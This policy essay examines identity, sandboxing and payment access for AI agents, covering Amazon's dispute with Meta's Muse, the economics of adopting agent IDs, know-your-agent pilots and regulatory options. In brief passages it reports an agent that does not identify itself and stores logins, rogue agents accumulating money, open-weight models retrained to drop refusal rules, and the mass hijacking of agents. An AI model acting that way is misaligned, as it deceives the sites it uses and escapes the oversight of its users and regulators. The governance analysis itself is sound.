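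Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself and that it appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse can use passwords from secure storage without seeing them. This resembles a credential broker and would protect customers, but Amazon can't check it from outside. Hardware attestation like Airlock's might let Meta prove such a claim, though Amazon still wouldn't have to admit the agent.

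The dispute also shows why a developer might avoid labeling its agent. If Amazon blocks every agent that identifies itself, the developer loses access by being honest and gains nothing in return. The economists Andrey Fradkin and Alex Imas propose a bargain, which Rinehart (2026) discusses in *The Coming Fight to Define the Agentic Web*. Users would have a right to deploy an agent if it worked through their own browser and login, acted only at their direction, identified itself as acting for a specific user, and collected no more data than the transaction needed.

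Rinehart replies that this would override private contracts and force companies to rebuild their systems before anyone has settled the standards. One person's agent can also run many copies at once, which makes it faster than a human personal shopper. That is a good argument for limiting speed and volume, but a weaker one for banning a single agent that buys one pair of shoes. A narrower rule might let platforms refuse agents based on their behavior, but require any platform with its own shopping agent to publish its conditions and apply them equally to all outside agents.

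Not all platforms follow Amazon's approach. Rinehart reports that eBay bans agents that buy on a user's behalf, while Shopify allows them if a person reviews the purchase. Google developed a shopping protocol with Shopify, Etsy, Wayfair, Target and Walmart. The European Commission opened an antitrust investigation into Meta's restrictions on other companies' chatbots on WhatsApp.

### Why sandboxes spread more easily than IDs

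A company that sandboxes its agent benefits even if no other company does, but an ID is of little use until websites recognise it. If a is the share of agents that carry an ID, r is the share of websites that check for one, and the two are independent, IDs matter in only a × r of encounters between agents and websites. That is 1% of encounters when both shares are 10%, and 25% when both are 50%. By contrast, sandboxing 10% of agents would give some protection in all of those agents' work.

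This makes adoption hard to start. Suppose an agent visits 200 websites a year, an ID costs $2 a year, and each site that recognises it saves the user five cents' worth of trouble. The ID pays for itself only if at least 40 of the sites recognise it. Websites, in turn, have no reason to build a check for an ID that few agents carry.

Access to payments can break the deadlock. If the traveller would pay $20 a year for an agent that can use a card, and the card network accepts only agents with an ID, the $2 is worth paying even if no website ever checks the ID. Honest agents would already benefit from being recognised, because banks' fraud systems look for warning signs that are normal behaviour for agents. *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud* (Daly, 2026) quotes Lev Brodsky of the payments company FinteqHub, who gives the example of a purchase at 3 a.m. from a cloud server,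 with none of the usual signs of a person using the site. A verified ID could help the bank avoid declining such a purchase by mistake.

Malicious agents have little reason to enrol, since an ID would make them easier to trace or block. Their absence still tells a website something. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 agents are malicious and that none of those 100 enrol:

| Share of honest agents that enrol | Honest agents without an ID | Malicious share of agents without an ID |
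|---|---|---|
| None | 9,900 | 1% |
| 90% | 990 | About 9% |
| 99% | 99 | About 50% |

As enrolment rises, websites have more reason to distrust agents without an ID, which worries small developers. At 99% enrolment, a website that blocks every unidentified agent turns away 99 honest ones to stop 100 malicious ones. If those 99 belong mostly to hobbyists and small companies, websites become more likely to shut these developers out as more agents enrol. The calculation assumes that no fraudster buys a genuine ID, but some certainly would.

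Requirements for card payments can also push agents to other ways of paying. Hadfield and colleagues want to limit agents' access to payment systems, partly to stop rogue agents from accumulating money, but they warn that blocked agents may turn to cryptocurrency, where payments often require no identity check. They suggest that developers train agents to refuse cryptocurrency unless a person authorises it. This could prevent some accidents and unauthorised spending, but a malicious user could retrain an open-weight model to ignore the rule.

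### Rules, proposals and pilots in late 2026

Few public rules deal with agent identity directly, and some of the strictest rules in force are private:

| Measure | Status | What it means for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Bans by Amazon, eBay and the bank JPMorgan Chase | In force, as company policies | Keep outside agents from shopping or entering customers' accounts |
| US banking agencies' guidance on model risk, April 2026 | In effect | Leaves generative and agentic AI out of its scope |
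| NIST's agent standards and identity work | In development, voluntary | Could give companies common methods |
| Hong Kong's "know your agent" tests | Trials, reported in August 2026 | Explore how banks could identify customers' agents |
| Visa, BILL and Billtrust | Live pilot | Lets agents pay approved invoices |
| J.P. Morgan's Kinexys and Hyundai Card | First phase complete | Lets an agent request currency trades under a signed mandate |
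| Bills in Argentina and Delaware | Proposals | Would create companies that AI agents run |

In February 2026, NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative, and its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on how organisations could identify agents and control what they may access. A concept paper comes well before a standard, and NIST's standards don't bind private companies unless a law, a regulator or a contract adopts them. Even so, a common method would help small developers, who could follow one set of instructions instead of five.

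"Know your agent" adapts "know your customer", the checks banks make before opening an account. PYMNTS's *Hong Kong Tests ‘Know Your Agent’ Controls in Payment Workflows* (2026) reports that Hong Kong is starting to test how banks might identify the agents acting for their customers.

The US House Financial Services Committee discussed agents at a hearing on September 2, 2026, but the hearing created no rule. Heath Tarbert, of the stablecoin company Circle, said that agents need programmable payment systems that run around the clock. Circle has a financial interest in that view because it would profit from more stablecoin payments. According to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Test the Rules for AI Agents That Move Money* (2026), lawmakers pressed Circle on which identity controls are needed when software starts a transaction.

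The two payment pilots have gone further. In the first, an agent starts payment of an invoice the buyer has already approved. Billtrust, which works for the supplier, uses Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol to recognise the agent, and BILL, which works for the buyer, then completes the payment. In the second, an agent belonging to Hyundai Card, a South Korean card company, manages euros in a Frankfurt account and can ask to exchange currency. An agent at Kinexys, J.P. Morgan's blockchain unit, checks the Hyundai agent's identity and compares the request with a signed mandate. It then makes the trade, refers the request to a person or refuses it.

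These pilots are evidence that the steps can work together, but they provide little evidence about fraud, because the companies already know each other and the agents are allowed only a narrow range of actions. The Kinexys test also involved only one agent on each side, though later phases will connect one agent to many. Daly considers both pilots far from having agents choose suppliers and negotiate terms on their own. An airline that receives requests from thousands of strangers' agents has a harder problem than the companies in either pilot.

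Hsu and colleagues point to a more basic gap. No published standard gives banks a testable way to state what an agent may do and what contains it. They propose a record with five parts:

S = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C)

For a bank's travel agent, T might be that a person approves each purchase, and O might be that the agent handles only staff trips. A⁺ lists permitted actions, such as buying a ticket, and A⁻ lists forbidden ones, such as adding a payee. C names the controls, such as a proxy and a $300 card. The bank would first assert the record, then test it, and for greater assurance have an independent assessor repeat the tests. Changing the model could void the record. The proposal is a working draft, but it usefully describes isolation and identity together, since a relying party needs to know both.

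The bills in Argentina and Delaware would go much further than identifying agents. Hadfield and colleagues report that Argentina's Congress is considering giving agents a form of legal personhood through companies like those Arbel and colleagues propose. People might use such a company to shift liability away from themselves, unless the law required it to hold enough assets or insurance.

### Standards, access conditions and laws

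Voluntary standards are the easiest of the three approaches to change when they turn out to be wrong. Hadfield and colleagues think their ID system could start as one, without a new law or government body. Chan is also optimistic that companies will build most of what agents need, because users want agents they can control and that websites accept. But adoption is optional, and companies have less reason to pay for protections that mostly benefit other people.

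Access conditions are stronger. A card network or bank can refuse agents that don't meet its requirements, and it can change those requirements without waiting for a legislature. Such conditions are probably the quickest way to get honest agents to carry IDs. They also give the most power to the companies that the gatekeeping objection is about, so they need published criteria, a way to appeal, and a route for people who run their own models. A small deposit or a low spending cap could provide that route, because either one limits the harm an unknown agent can do, and neither requires a well-known company to vouch for the agent.

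Legal mandates can reach companies that would never volunteer, though criminals can ignore a mandate as easily as a voluntary standard. Mandates make most sense for a few activities in which one bad agent could do great harm. Hadfield and colleagues mention opening bank accounts, renting AI chips and synthesising biological materials. A law that required an ID for every web page would subject everyone to surveillance for little gain in safety.

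Chan finds that giving businesses a way to verify official identity documents is the only task that clearly needs governments. For the rest, Chan recommends that governments first monitor whether agent infrastructure is secure, fair and compatible, and act if it isn't. The case for acting earlier is stronger for failures that spread across many companies. Stock exchanges can halt trading during a sudden fall, and US regulators standardised those halts only after the crash of 1987. A similar mechanism could pause agents' payments after a mass hijacking, but competing companies may not build one together unless required to. Hsu and colleagues warn that if no shared framework is in place, rules written after a serious accident would probably be crude.

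Legislation may be most needed to protect privacy. A registry can promise to reveal a name only under a court order, but that promise offers little protection if the police can demand the records without one. A law could specify who may open an escrowed identity, for what kind of harm, and when the registry must delete its logs. It could also require the registry to tell the person afterwards that someone had accessed their identity.
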